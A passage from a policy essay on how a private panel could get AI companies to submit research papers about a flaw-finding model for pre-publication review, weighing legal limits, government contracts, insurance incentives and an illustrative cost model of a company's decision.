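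The First Amendment restricts only governments, so a private panel can ask its members to delay publication, and a conference can reject any paper. This is a strong reason to base a panel's authority on contracts and to keep government officials from directing its rulings.

### Government purchasing and insurance

A government that buys AI services can set conditions it could not impose by law. US defense contracts often require the contractor to get approval before releasing even unclassified information about the work, though they usually exempt basic research. An agency that helped pay for the flaw-finding model could require the developers to submit the paper.

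A review requirement in a government contract would be harder to apply to research that the company paid for itself. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what they said outside the funded program. An agency might defend a review requirement as a way of protecting the systems it buys, but this argument weakens as the research gets further from those systems. A company could also do its government work through a subsidiary and publish through the parent. The requirement would be most effective with firms that depend on a few large public contracts, and its effect would also depend on which officials are in office.

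Insurers helped make INPO's inspections hard for nuclear operators to refuse. A company that insures AI developers could similarly charge less to those that submit their manuscripts, or decline to cover harm from papers published without review. It will do so only if it expects to pay for that harm, and at present it has little reason to expect that.

Duball reports that litigation is a growing risk for AI companies. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face. But these claims concern what AI systems say or do. American courts seldom hold publishers liable when a reader misuses accurate information. In a rare exception in 1997, an appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, but only after the publisher had conceded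 for the purposes of the ruling that it meant to help criminals. The flaw-finding model's developers do not intend to help criminals.

State officials can't simply order insurers to consider whether AI companies submit their research for review. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had coerced insurers and banks into cutting ties with it over its advocacy. A regulator who pushed insurers to drop companies that publish without review might face the same accusation. Large AI companies can also insure themselves.

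### Working through one company's decision

Suppose a company loses $1 million for every week it holds a paper back, and review takes four weeks. It puts the cost of a leak at $50 million. With 12 readers and the illustrative 0.5 percent chance that each leaks, the chance of a leak is 6 percent. Submitting the manuscript then costs it:

4 × $1 million + 0.06 × $50 million = $7 million

Suppose a law fined companies $1 million for skipping the review, which is the maximum penalty for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act. The company would still save $6 million by not submitting. The smallest company the RAISE Act covers takes in more than $1 million a day.

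The panel has to make submitting research less burdensome for companies and refusing more damaging to them. The table adds one change at a time. Its figures are illustrative, like those above, and assume that someone always notices when a company skips review.

| Change, added in order | Cost of submitting | Cost of skipping review | Does the company submit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $7 million | $1 million | No |
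| Review takes two weeks | $5 million | $1 million | No |
| Four people read the manuscript instead of 12 | $3 million | $1 million | No |
| Company forfeits a $2 million deposit | $3 million | $3 million | It has no preference |
| Company has a 10 percent chance of losing government work that earns it $15 million | $3 million | $4.5 million | Yes |
| Insurer takes $500,000 off the premium for submitting | $3 million | $5 million | Yes |

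Penalties and incentives alone would not have been enough. If the review still took four weeks and 12 people still read the manuscript, they would total $5 million, against a cost of $7 million. The panel can make two of the most helpful changes, a faster review and fewer readers, without a legislature.

The company would lose its deposit and the government work, and pay the fine, only if someone noticed that it had skipped the review. With all the changes in place, it would submit only if it thought the chance of being caught was above about 56 percent. A published paper is easy to find, but somebody has to recognize that it belonged on the panel's list. The auditor's sample of unreviewed papers would help with that.

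The calculation also leaves out the risk that the panel delays the paper. If the delay would last another 26 weeks at the same $1 million a week, each percentage point of that risk adds $260,000 to the expected cost of submitting. At a risk of about 8 percent, the company stops submitting. Companies would therefore submit the manuscripts that probably need no restriction and withhold the ones the panel exists to catch. A company that expected an even chance of delay would face a total cost of $16 million, and would submit only if the fine exceeded $12 million. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but not for publishing a paper.

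Making a restriction less costly would be easier. If the company could keep using the method in its own products and could later prove that it had the idea first, a delay might cost it $100,000 a week instead of $1 million. A 50% chance of a 26-week delay would then add only $1.3 million. Submitting would cost $4.3 million in total, compared with $5 million for refusing, so the company would submit.

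This would do little for university groups and companies that give their models away. The panel could set aside part of its members' annual contributions to compensate these groups and companies for a long delay, much as inventors under a secrecy order can claim compensation from the government.
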